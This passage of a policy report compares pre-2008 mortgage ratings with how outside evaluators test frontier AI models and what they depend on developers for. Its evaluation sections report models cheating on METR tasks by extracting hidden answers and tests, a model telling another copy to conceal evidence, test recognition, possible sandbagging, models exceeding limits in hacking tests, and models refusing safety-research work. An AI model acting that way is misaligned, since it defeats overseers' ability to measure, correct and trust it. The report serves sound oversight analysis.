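They then estimated how the triple-A cushion varied with a deal's forecast default rate, interest margin, bond insurance and geographic spread. They counted any change over time that these factors did not explain as a change in how strict the agencies were.

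The agencies became stricter from 2001 to the end of 2004. From early 2005 to mid-2007, the average subprime cushion stayed about level while the loans grew much riskier. For deals of equal risk, the cushion shrank by 13 percentage points for subprime and 3 points for Alt-A. These are large changes, since the cushion over the whole period averaged 17.6% for subprime deals and 6.9% for Alt-A deals. Moody's stated that its loss protection rose by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, but cushions rose over only part of that period and stopped rising when the loans were getting worse fastest.

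About half of the decline in strictness came from slower growth in house prices, which peaked at the end of 2005. The agencies did not ask for enough extra protection as growth slowed. Most of the rest came from riskier loans, such as those with higher combined loan-to-value ratios or less documentation, and from the model's updated estimates of how risky such features were. Changes in geographic spread and in the deals' other protections made little difference.

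The study measures consistency over time, so it cannot show whether the standards of late 2004 were high enough. Ashcraft and colleagues also knew the outcome when they chose their variables, though they kept the model simple for that reason. They argue that the direction of the change does not depend on the details of the model, because early defaults were rising and loan terms were getting worse throughout the period.

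Their second test compared deals issued in the same quarter. When two deals had the same cushions but one had a forecast default rate 10% higher, its loans had 8% to 15% more early defaults. If the agencies had fully used the information, the forecast should not have helped predict defaults beyond what the cushions already showed. The pattern held in every year from 2001 to 2007, including years when few deals got into trouble. In almost every year, the simple model also predicted differences in early defaults better than the cushions did. That comparison favours the model, because it was designed to predict defaults in the first year, while a rating has to cover losses over the life of the bond. But the agencies had information that the model lacked, such as their views of individual lenders.

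The model was still far too optimistic about the last deals. It forecast a sharp rise in defaults for 2006 and 2007, but the actual rise was much larger. Better use of the available information would have made the cushions thicker, but it would not have shown how bad the losses would be.

### Would accurate loan data have been enough?

The New York Fed model used the same kind of investor records in which other economists found hidden second mortgages and false claims of occupancy, yet it still showed rising risk. The agencies could therefore have required larger cushions against losses without detecting any of the false entries.

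The SEC staff's illustration, with a required cushion of 20%, gives a rough sense of scale. Correcting for hidden second mortgages raised the cushion to about 22% in the earlier calculation. Instead adding the 13 points that subprime deals lost after 2004 raises the original 20% to 33%. The last column shows what happens if the pool loses 25%.

| Triple-A cushion | What the agency corrects | Loss on the triple-A tranche |
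|---|---|---|
| 20% | nothing | 6.25% |
| 22% | hidden second mortgages | 3.8% |
| 33% | the relaxation after 2004 | none |

The table combines an illustration with an average from real deals, so its exact figures mean little. But the second row shows why accurate data would not have been enough. If the pool has a one-in-ten chance of losing 25%, the tranche with a 22% cushion has an expected loss of about 0.38%, more than 200 times Moody's triple-A limit.

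Accurate data would have mattered more for CDOs. In the earlier example, hidden second mortgages raised the expected loss on a pool by a tenth. If the pools' losses rise by that proportion, from 5.5% to 6.05%, the CDO in the first table loses 13% on its triple-A notes instead of nothing. A somewhat deeper slump would have wiped out those notes even if the data had been accurate.

Low-documentation loans are harder to classify. Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with many of them did worse than other risky deals with the same cushions. One explanation is that borrowers overstated their incomes, which checking might have revealed. Another is that lenders began giving these loans to weaker borrowers, so a model fitted to older loans understated the risk. The second problem would remain even if every field on the tape matched the lender's file.

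### House prices and everything that depended on them

The best evidence that house prices were the largest cause comes from a 2008 study by Gerardi and three co-authors, which Ashcraft and colleagues discuss. The study found that models fitted to pre-crisis data account reasonably well for the rise in defaults when given the actual path of house prices. The models predicted fairly well how borrowers behave when prices fall, but the people using them did not expect prices to fall so far.

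The effects of this cause cannot simply be separated from those of the others, because the causes made each other worse. Suppose the data for the $300,000 house in the earlier example include the $240,000 mortgage but omit the second one of $60,000. If the price rises by 15%, the borrower can sell for $345,000 and repay both loans, and the false entry does no harm. If the price falls by 15%, to $255,000, the borrower still has $15,000 of equity according to the data, but the debts actually exceed the value of the house by $45,000. An accurately reported loan with no down payment is just as exposed to a fall in prices. Risky loans and false data therefore did most of their damage when prices fell, and falling prices did more damage because there were so many risky or misreported loans.

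The low correlation assumption in CDO ratings came partly from the same failure to take a national fall in house prices seriously. Mortgage bonds from different deals defaulted together mainly because house prices fell in so many places at once. An analyst who took that possibility seriously would have raised the correlation as well as the expected losses. S&P used a figure of 40 in 100, while its former CDO head thought 80 or 90 was right, but this low figure should not count as a wholly separate cause of the wrong ratings.

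### Relaxed standards and pay

Senator Levin said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the agencies let Wall Street affect their analysis and "did it for the money." Ashcraft and colleagues found that the agencies became less strict when arrangers were issuing around 250 new deals a quarter, the most in their data. Several economic theories predict this, since generous ratings earn agencies the most in a boom and the damage to their reputation comes later. It is less clear that these theories can explain why the agencies became stricter from 2001 to 2004.

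Ashcraft and colleagues consider two other explanations for the decline in strictness. Agencies may have aimed to rate "through the cycle", without reacting to every swing in the economy. But strictness declined even when the researchers held house price growth fixed, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Agencies may also have been slow to learn. Cushions grew thicker after many loans from 2001 and 2002 defaulted early, and standards slipped when few loans from 2003 to 2005 did. The researchers cannot determine how much of the decline was due to incentives.

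For CDOs, Griffin and Tang made a more direct test by comparing one agency's ratings team with its surveillance team. Both teams used the same model, but only the ratings team dealt with the arrangers. In 355 CDOs where the surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating, the surveillance team's correlation measure was 14.9% higher on average. The surveillance team also rated the CDO's assets at least one notch lower in 36.8% of deals and at least one notch higher in only 9.9%. The difference in correlation was near zero at first and grew from 2005 to 2007. It also appeared in CDOs that had already bought nearly all their assets, so later purchases do not explain it.

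The surveillance team's correlations also predicted later downgrades better. Griffin and Tang think the ratings team's commercial role explains the difference, since the surveillance team was commonly thought to be paid less and have fewer staff. But the effect was modest. Each one-unit difference in the correlation measure doubled the odds of a worse downgrade, and the average difference was 0.116, which implies odds about 9% higher. Even with inputs from the surveillance team, which was under less commercial pressure, about four in five of the CDOs passed the agency's triple-A test, because both teams used the same model.

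The test compared two teams using the same model, so it cannot show whether commercial motives had shaped the model itself, for example through S&P's decisions not to pay for a new one. The court cases do not answer this either. Mandel notes that S&P settled the government's lawsuit in 2015 and Moody's settled a similar one in 2017. He says neither case produced enough evidence for a finding of fraud, but both ended before a court had decided that question. Commercial pressure probably made the CDO ratings worse, but removing it would not have given anyone the right forecast for house prices.

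### Two warnings from outside the ratings

A Senate investigation concluded that Moody's and S&P knew as early as 2006 that high-risk mortgages were defaulting in large numbers and kept giving investment-grade ratings to bonds that depended on them. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports this alongside one agency's reply that it "did not foresee the speed and extent of the housing downturn." Both statements can be true, since a rise in missed payments does not show how far house prices will fall. But others were already drawing conclusions about prices and losses well before the agencies changed most of their ratings.

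In October 2006, Mark Zandi of Moody's Economy.com forecast falling house prices based on an assessment of local housing markets. According to Ashcraft and colleagues, the house price formula in Moody's ratings model instead used interest rates and price growth in the two previous periods. Such a formula tends to predict further rises after a run of rises and gives little warning of a downturn until price growth has started to slow.

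Zandi did not predict the full slump, and a rating committee did not have to adopt one economist's view. But a triple-A bond is supposed to survive conditions much worse than the most likely ones, so once a fall in prices became likely, the agencies should have made their severe scenario more severe too. That would have raised the average forecast loss and thickened the cushions on the last deals of 2006 and those of 2007, which turned out to be among the worst.

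The second warning was a fall in the ABX indexes, which began trading in 2006 and tracked the price of insurance against losses on fixed baskets of subprime bonds. Each index covered bonds with the same original grade and fell when traders charged more for the insurance. The index for the lowest investment-grade bonds fell steeply in February 2007, about five months before Moody's and S&P began their mass downgrades in July.

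The traders relied on information that the bonds' initial ratings did not include. Monthly reports showed how many borrowers in existing deals had stopped paying, and Ashcraft and colleagues note that ABX prices often moved sharply when new reports came out. Traders could also profit from bad news by buying the insurance. The agencies could see the payment reports too, but they reacted more slowly, partly because they believed investors wanted stable ratings. That belief may excuse some delay in downgrading old bonds, but it does not excuse giving new bonds the old cushions, since a new bond has no earlier rating to keep stable.

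Market prices were also wrong at times. In October 2009 the ABX price for triple-A subprime bonds issued in late 2006 and early 2007 was 34% of face value, against about 80% for those issued in late 2005. The 34% price was probably much too low, even allowing for the poor quality of the loans behind those bonds, given how well subprime triple-A bonds had done by 2013 in Ospina and Uhlig's data. It reflected fear and a shortage of buyers as well as expected losses.

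Not every market price contained a warning. Ashcraft and colleagues cite a study by Manuel Adelino, who found that the initial prices of junior triple-A mortgage bonds, the lowest-ranking triple-A bonds in a deal, bore no relation to how the bonds later performed. Buyers of those bonds had apparently relied on the rating, so the prices contained no information beyond it.

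## What do outside evaluators of AI models receive from the developer?

An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests an AI model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Before a model is released, only its developer can run it and there is no public record of how it performs, so the evaluator has to get access to the model from the developer, along with most of the facts about how the developer made it. Traders who marked down subprime bonds in early 2007 were less dependent on others, because they could read monthly reports on which borrowers had stopped paying without needing anyone's permission.

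### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. According to METR, nearly all of its work is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, and its donors include the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they subsidise its testing and some of its other research by giving it large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which they bill the use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

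UK AISI also tests models itself. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Taxpayers fund both. Among private evaluators, Apollo Research looks for deception by models, and Irregular, a security company, tests their hacking ability. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment, but OpenAI does not name them, so its account does not show whether Apollo or Irregular accepts.

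Several of these organisations often examine the same model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it had worked with METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the two government institutes. The system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, has separate sections on hacking tests by Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI, and another on Apollo's tests for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

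Evaluators sometimes work without the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with developers. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### What the developer decides

The developer first decides which version of the model an evaluator may test. By default, OpenAI provides versions it intends for the public, and it grants deeper access when it thinks a test requires it. This can include a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse 30 of them. An evaluator testing the public version would measure a 30% success rate, which is a fair estimate for an ordinary user but too low for someone who has bypassed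 the safeguards.

Access to a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer, can also change what evaluators learn from a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes a test in which Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be sandbagging. But Apollo also had the reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised a test. Apollo would have missed these signs if it had seen only the answers.

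A third decision concerns the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier steps and retry after a mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in view. UK AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million in one set of hacking exercises improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the new limit. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This should prevent some scores from being too low, but several evaluators may then start from the same instructions.

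An evaluator could not work all this out from public documents alone. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning used to bring out what a model can do.

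The format of a test can change how models compare. On a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. SecureBio later ran its harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. An evaluator who had copied OpenAI's format would probably have found the same tie.

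Developers also set the schedule. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends that they allow at least 20 business days for evaluating most serious risks.

Finally, the developer can control what evaluators publish and whom they talk to. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts, under which research must be "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date, and the evaluator's own work based on those outputs. An evaluator who finds a problem before release therefore needs OpenAI's approval to publish it. Another excerpt exempts results from the publicly released version, so after launch an evaluator can repeat the test on that version and, if the problem appears there too,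 publish freely.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI had given METR access to the final checkpoint (the model as saved at the end of training) and to a "railfree" version without guardrails. It also provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

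METR set out to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model. It gives a model software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours, then fits a curve relating the time a task takes people to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR wrote, ran and scored the tasks itself, so this part of the evaluation depended on OpenAI only for the model.

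The measurement failed for another reason. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it put code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such cases:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
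|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, OpenAI notes that METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 roughly halved, from about 13 hours to about 6, when METR disqualified the cheating. METR does not regard any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removes the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and 270 hours is far beyond what the task suite can reliably measure.

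METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on "other benchmark scores shared with us by OpenAI". METR and others had measured the trend independently, but a single model could still be far above it. The evidence about this model came largely from OpenAI, and METR does not report checking those scores.

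METR based its view of the model's behaviour on its own observations and on information from OpenAI. It saw the model cheat, and saw that the model's reasoning included thoughts about the test environment. OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these incidents had come to light, arguing that if OpenAI's monitoring catches overt misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR also counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company did not train the model against its written reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions.

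This argument has two weak points, and METR acknowledges the more important one. A successor model might produce fewer incidents because it had learned to hide them, which would be more worrying. METR wrote that telling this apart from a real improvement is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The second is that METR could learn about incidents inside OpenAI, and about how OpenAI had trained the model, only from OpenAI, so an incident that OpenAI had missed or withheld would not have changed METR's conclusion.

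METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. The two sides had an informal understanding that this review would cover secrets and intellectual property, not conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

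The US government had more influence on the release of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the announcement and, at their request, started with a limited preview for a small group of partners.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, done by March 2023, should not be considered audits. It had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. By 2026 METR could usually publish its findings, but the developer still had to approve the text.

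### The checklist behind the GPT-5 evaluation

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. METR used an automated reviewer to read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this method detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

However carefully METR read the model's reasoning, that finding could have been wrong if OpenAI had trained the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning or had given METR an edited version. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", a set of statements about the model for OpenAI to confirm or deny. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements and its reading of the reasoning were not misleading.

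METR later published a similar checklist that it had sent to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each item concerns something that could make a test misleading without the tester noticing:

| Assumption the developer is asked to confirm | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| No training silently reduced a dangerous capability | The model looks weaker than it could easily become |
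| METR knows of every special tool or way of running the model | Staff get better results than METR can |
| Nobody trained the reasoning to look harmless | The reasoning hides what a monitor is looking for |
| Monitoring during training found no sandbagging, even in earlier versions | Low scores may be deliberate |
| METR's access is enough to match the best performance seen internally | METR's measurement is too low |

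Readers of the GPT-5 evaluation could not judge OpenAI's answers in detail. Sato, a METR employee, wrote in an online comment that the published version left out details and specific wording about the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

### Anthropic's sabotage report

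In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to review the argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated 28 October, METR judged Anthropic's evidence, whereas for the GPT-5 evaluation it built its own case from new tests.

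METR also had more time and more information. The official review began on 20 August, ran for about ten weeks and covered models that were already public. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a review by its own stress-testing team, samples from its tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence behind an earlier decision about their ability to act autonomously. METR received permission to talk with Apollo about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4, which the two evaluators presumably could not have discussed otherwise.

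To check the checklist answers, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak confirmation, but it came from someone who had not filled in the checklist.

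Follow-up questions were more useful. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but its first answer was unreliable on a central point. METR's main disagreement with the report was that Opus 4 might reason toward bad ends without writing this down, which is more plausible if training has put pressure on the reasoning. An evaluator who had accepted the form as submitted would have been too confident on this question.

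Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models. To support this, it gave METR estimates of the growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR said they "were not able to directly verify" these estimates. They also said that the estimates and some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed were the only redacted material that affected their assessment.

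METR eventually agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones in its drafts, but three significant and nine minor ones in the final version, mostly because Anthropic had addressed the others.

METR has reviewed later Anthropic reports in the same way. In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but noted some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and suspected there might be more. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for a May 2026 review of the company's claims about automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including its internal tests of AI research ability.

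Anthropic gave one METR employee more direct access in March 2026. The employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This access let METR test the systems directly instead of relying on Anthropic's description of them.

### A government evaluation

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released would sabotage AI safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do its job badly on purpose. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and the unreleased Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work.

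The developers let UK AISI read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5. METR had read GPT-5's reasoning the previous summer, so two evaluators could report on the same model with different evidence. The institute's finding of no sabotage is weaker for GPT-5 because it had less chance to spot a plan that the model had not carried out.

Other parts of the test depended less on the developers. UK AISI imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after intercepting the requests it sent to Anthropic to work out how it functioned. It checked the imitation against records of its own staff using Claude Code. On ordinary coding tasks, the models it tested could hardly distinguish the imitation from real use, but they judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. An Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, simulated the user and the surrounding computer systems, but the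 researchers read a sample of the transcripts that an automated grader had flagged and found only false alarms.

Souly and colleagues draw a limited conclusion. Their tests covered only a limited set of scenarios and would miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it, or that waits for some other trigger.

The following table sets the four evaluations side by side.

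| Evaluation | Input | Source | Did the evaluator check it? | Did others receive the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5, August 2025 | Raw reasoning | OpenAI | Read it, but relied on OpenAI for how training had affected it | Apollo did; UK AISI did not for its 2026 study |
| | Checklist answers | OpenAI | Relied on them | Anthropic later answered a similar list |
| METR, sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report and internal review | Anthropic | Questioned staff in writing and in calls | METR does not say |
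| | Checklist answers | Anthropic | Follow-up questions, one interview | OpenAI had answered a similar list |
| | Effective compute estimates | Anthropic | Could not | METR does not say |
| UK AISI, sabotage tests, April 2026 | Unreleased Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Ran its own tests | UK AISI does not say |
| | Imitation of Claude Code | Built by UK AISI | Compared it with real use | Not applicable |
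| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions | OpenAI | Ran its own tests | UK AISI tested the model with hacking filters off in July |
| | Codex setup guide | OpenAI | No results from it published | Written for outside assessors generally |
| | Questionnaire answers, incidents, benchmark scores | OpenAI | No check reported | METR does not say |

### Why developers set limits

Developers mainly cite security and confidentiality as reasons for limiting evaluators' access. A model without safeguards would be useful to criminals, who could steal access to it from an evaluator. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and later probed its systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

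According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved within METR know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but colleagues who might notice a mistake cannot see the work. In the sabotage review, METR could at first share Anthropic's drafts only within a small team.

Most of what Anthropic removed from the public version of its sabotage report was trade secrets, such as how it filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR agreed that competitors could have used these details and considered the redactions a reasonable balance. It also thinks it is reasonable for developers to check evaluators' reports for secrets. METR needs the companies' cooperation for future work, so it has some reason to accommodate them, but it had read the removed passages and publicly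 recommended that Anthropic summarise some of them.

Some tests are also too expensive for most outsiders. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review its method and results instead. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

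OpenAI has publicly explained its terms, but not how it decides how much time evaluators get before a release. Reed and colleagues observe that developers sometimes do pre-release testing under significant time pressure. METR had ten weeks for Anthropic's report, which shows how long a review can take when it isn't holding up a launch.

Access to models without safeguards may become harder to get. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits in hacking tests that UK AISI and Irregular ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI announced a review of its terms for outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Stricter terms could prevent such accidents, but evaluators who have to leave the safeguards on will measure less of what the model can do without them.

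## Which features of the ratings case apply to AI evaluators, and which do not?

Writers on AI policy have compared private overseers of AI with credit rating agencies since at least 2020, mostly because the party being examined chooses and pays the examiner. But the mortgage ratings also went wrong because the agencies relied on loan data they did not check, and none of them allowed properly for a national fall in house prices. Evaluators who take no money from developers could still share errors of that kind.

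| Feature of the mortgage ratings | Counterpart in AI evaluation | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangers supplied loan data that agencies did not verify | Developers supply facts about training, incidents and internal results | In part |
| Agencies used similar inputs and methods | Evaluators share some benchmarks, software and setup guides | In part |
| Arrangers chose and paid the agencies | Developers choose most evaluators and pay some | Choice: yes. Payment: in part |
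| Arrangers built bonds to pass the agencies' models | Developers tune models to known tests | Public leaderboards: yes. Private safety tests: little evidence |
| Investors took a second triple-A as confirmation | Readers count the evaluators who agree | Not so far |

### Who has made the comparison

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy regulation from one of them. The paper treats the rating agencies as a "cautionary tale" for this plan. The SEC barely supervised the agencies, and the paper's main lesson is that private regulators without strong supervision may compete by lowering their standards. It cites research on S&P, which lost standing after errors forced it to withdraw some ratings, and recovered by rating more optimistically than its competitors. The paper also recommends protecting competition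 and ensuring that governments can withdraw licences in practice. The threat of withdrawal was weak for rating agencies because so many financial rules had come to depend on them.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, applies the comparison to independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to certify AI developers. He expects developers to shop for a lenient certifier as arrangers shopped for ratings. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. This would improve the incentives, but the insurer would still need accurate information. Weil suggests basing premiums on a model's training compute, evaluations and planned use, and if the insurer got this information from the developer, any errors in it would affect the premiums. MBIA and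 Ambac insured CDOs made mostly of mortgage bonds even though their own capital was at stake.

Supporters of private verification tend to prefer comparing it to financial auditing rather than credit ratings. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that has written model legislation for such verifiers, calls auditing "perhaps the closest analogy". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. An article in Fortune (2026) supporting the bill expresses the hope that verification will become a sign of credibility, as financial audits did.

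Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw a more mixed lesson from auditing. They compare a model's system card to a company's financial statements, and its safety measures to the internal controls that auditors test. They also note that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. Before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for the company ($27 million) as from auditing it ($25 million). Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo and would gain from more demand for audits, but that gives them no reason to emphasize how audits fail.

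AI evaluators do some work like an auditor's and some like a rating agency's. An auditor can demand the records behind a company's accounts and check a sample of them. METR worked somewhat like an auditor when it questioned Anthropic about its answers and interviewed an employee, and more like a rating agency when it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who should audit AI, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity. One of the nine is the monitoring of risk in financial securities. The appendix shows that this means credit ratings, since it gives the number of staff at the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and uses a credit rating analyst's pay to measure how specialised the work is.

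Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as possible harm to outsiders and the cost of checking a company's claims. Public bodies were generally more involved in auditing where the scores were higher. Finance averaged 1.5, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI was given a range, 1.7 to 2.86, because so much about the technology is uncertain. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most critical model tests and leave governance audits and standard benchmarks to private firms under public oversight.

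The score for finance is hard to reconcile with the 2008 crisis. The study rates possible harm to outsiders as low because it took the figure from the British government's risk register, where the nearest entry was a technical failure at a large retail bank. Changing that score to high would raise the average to a little over 1.8. The study also rates the cost of checking as low, since checking in this industry consists of simulations and tests of logic. The rating agencies did work that way, but only because they did not examine the loan files. The study describes its measures as approximate and did not measure whether any of the regimes worked.

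### Facts that come from the developer

The largest difference in the evaluators' favour is that they run the model themselves, whereas the agencies never inspected a loan. If an evaluator watches a model break into a test server, a false statement by the developer cannot change that result.

Failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the result depends on the evaluator's tools, time and knowledge of the model. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower limit on what the model could do. Missing or false information from the developer therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is. Mortgage data had a similar bias, since leaving out a second mortgage could only make a loan look safer.

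Evaluators still depend on the developer for facts they can't learn by testing the finished model, such as how the developer trained it, what staff saw it do inside the company, and how it performed on internal tests. Brundage and colleagues describe METR's analysis of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which included a forecast of the company's future models. METR drew on OpenAI's private statements about its expectations and plans, which an outsider would find hard to check.

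An evaluator may not know for certain which model is answering. Drawing partly on their own experience, Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are overloaded, without notice. Suppose the full model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the compressed one solves 50, and 30% of requests reach the compressed one. Two evaluators testing in the same week would both measure about 57%, so comparing their results would not expose the error of about three points.

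Unlike the agencies, some evaluators ask about these matters, as METR does with its checklist. A written answer gives the evaluator something to question, which is how METR found that Anthropic's first answer about its training was unreliable. But two evaluators who ask the same employees the same question will probably get the same answer, even if it is wrong.

AI evaluators are also more open than the rating agencies were about their dependence on information from the developer. The rating agencies gave a general notice that they relied on arrangers' information, but an investor could not learn from it which facts mattered for a particular bond. METR lists in each report what it received from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception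 by the developer, but they consider the top two levels infeasible today.

This feature therefore applies in part. It matters less for assessing what a model can do, which evaluators can partly measure, than for assessing whether it hides its intentions, which requires knowing how the developer trained it.

### Shared methods and tools

The agencies' models differed, but they drew on the same loan data and the same history of rising house prices. AI evaluators seem to differ more. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators use different threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how), scoring rules and procedures. These differences make two evaluators less likely to make the same mistake, but they can also make comparing their findings difficult or meaningless, so readers have trouble telling whether the evaluators disagree.

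The overlap in tools is larger. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that AI developers and researchers concentrate on a few standard benchmarks. Stein and colleagues encourage government institutes to promote shared standards such as Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations. OpenAI gives outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex. In December 2025, METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards.

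Evaluators who share a guide, a harness or a task can also share its errors. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, models did much better with a higher token limit. If three evaluators had adopted the lower limit from the same guide, all three would have underestimated the models. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

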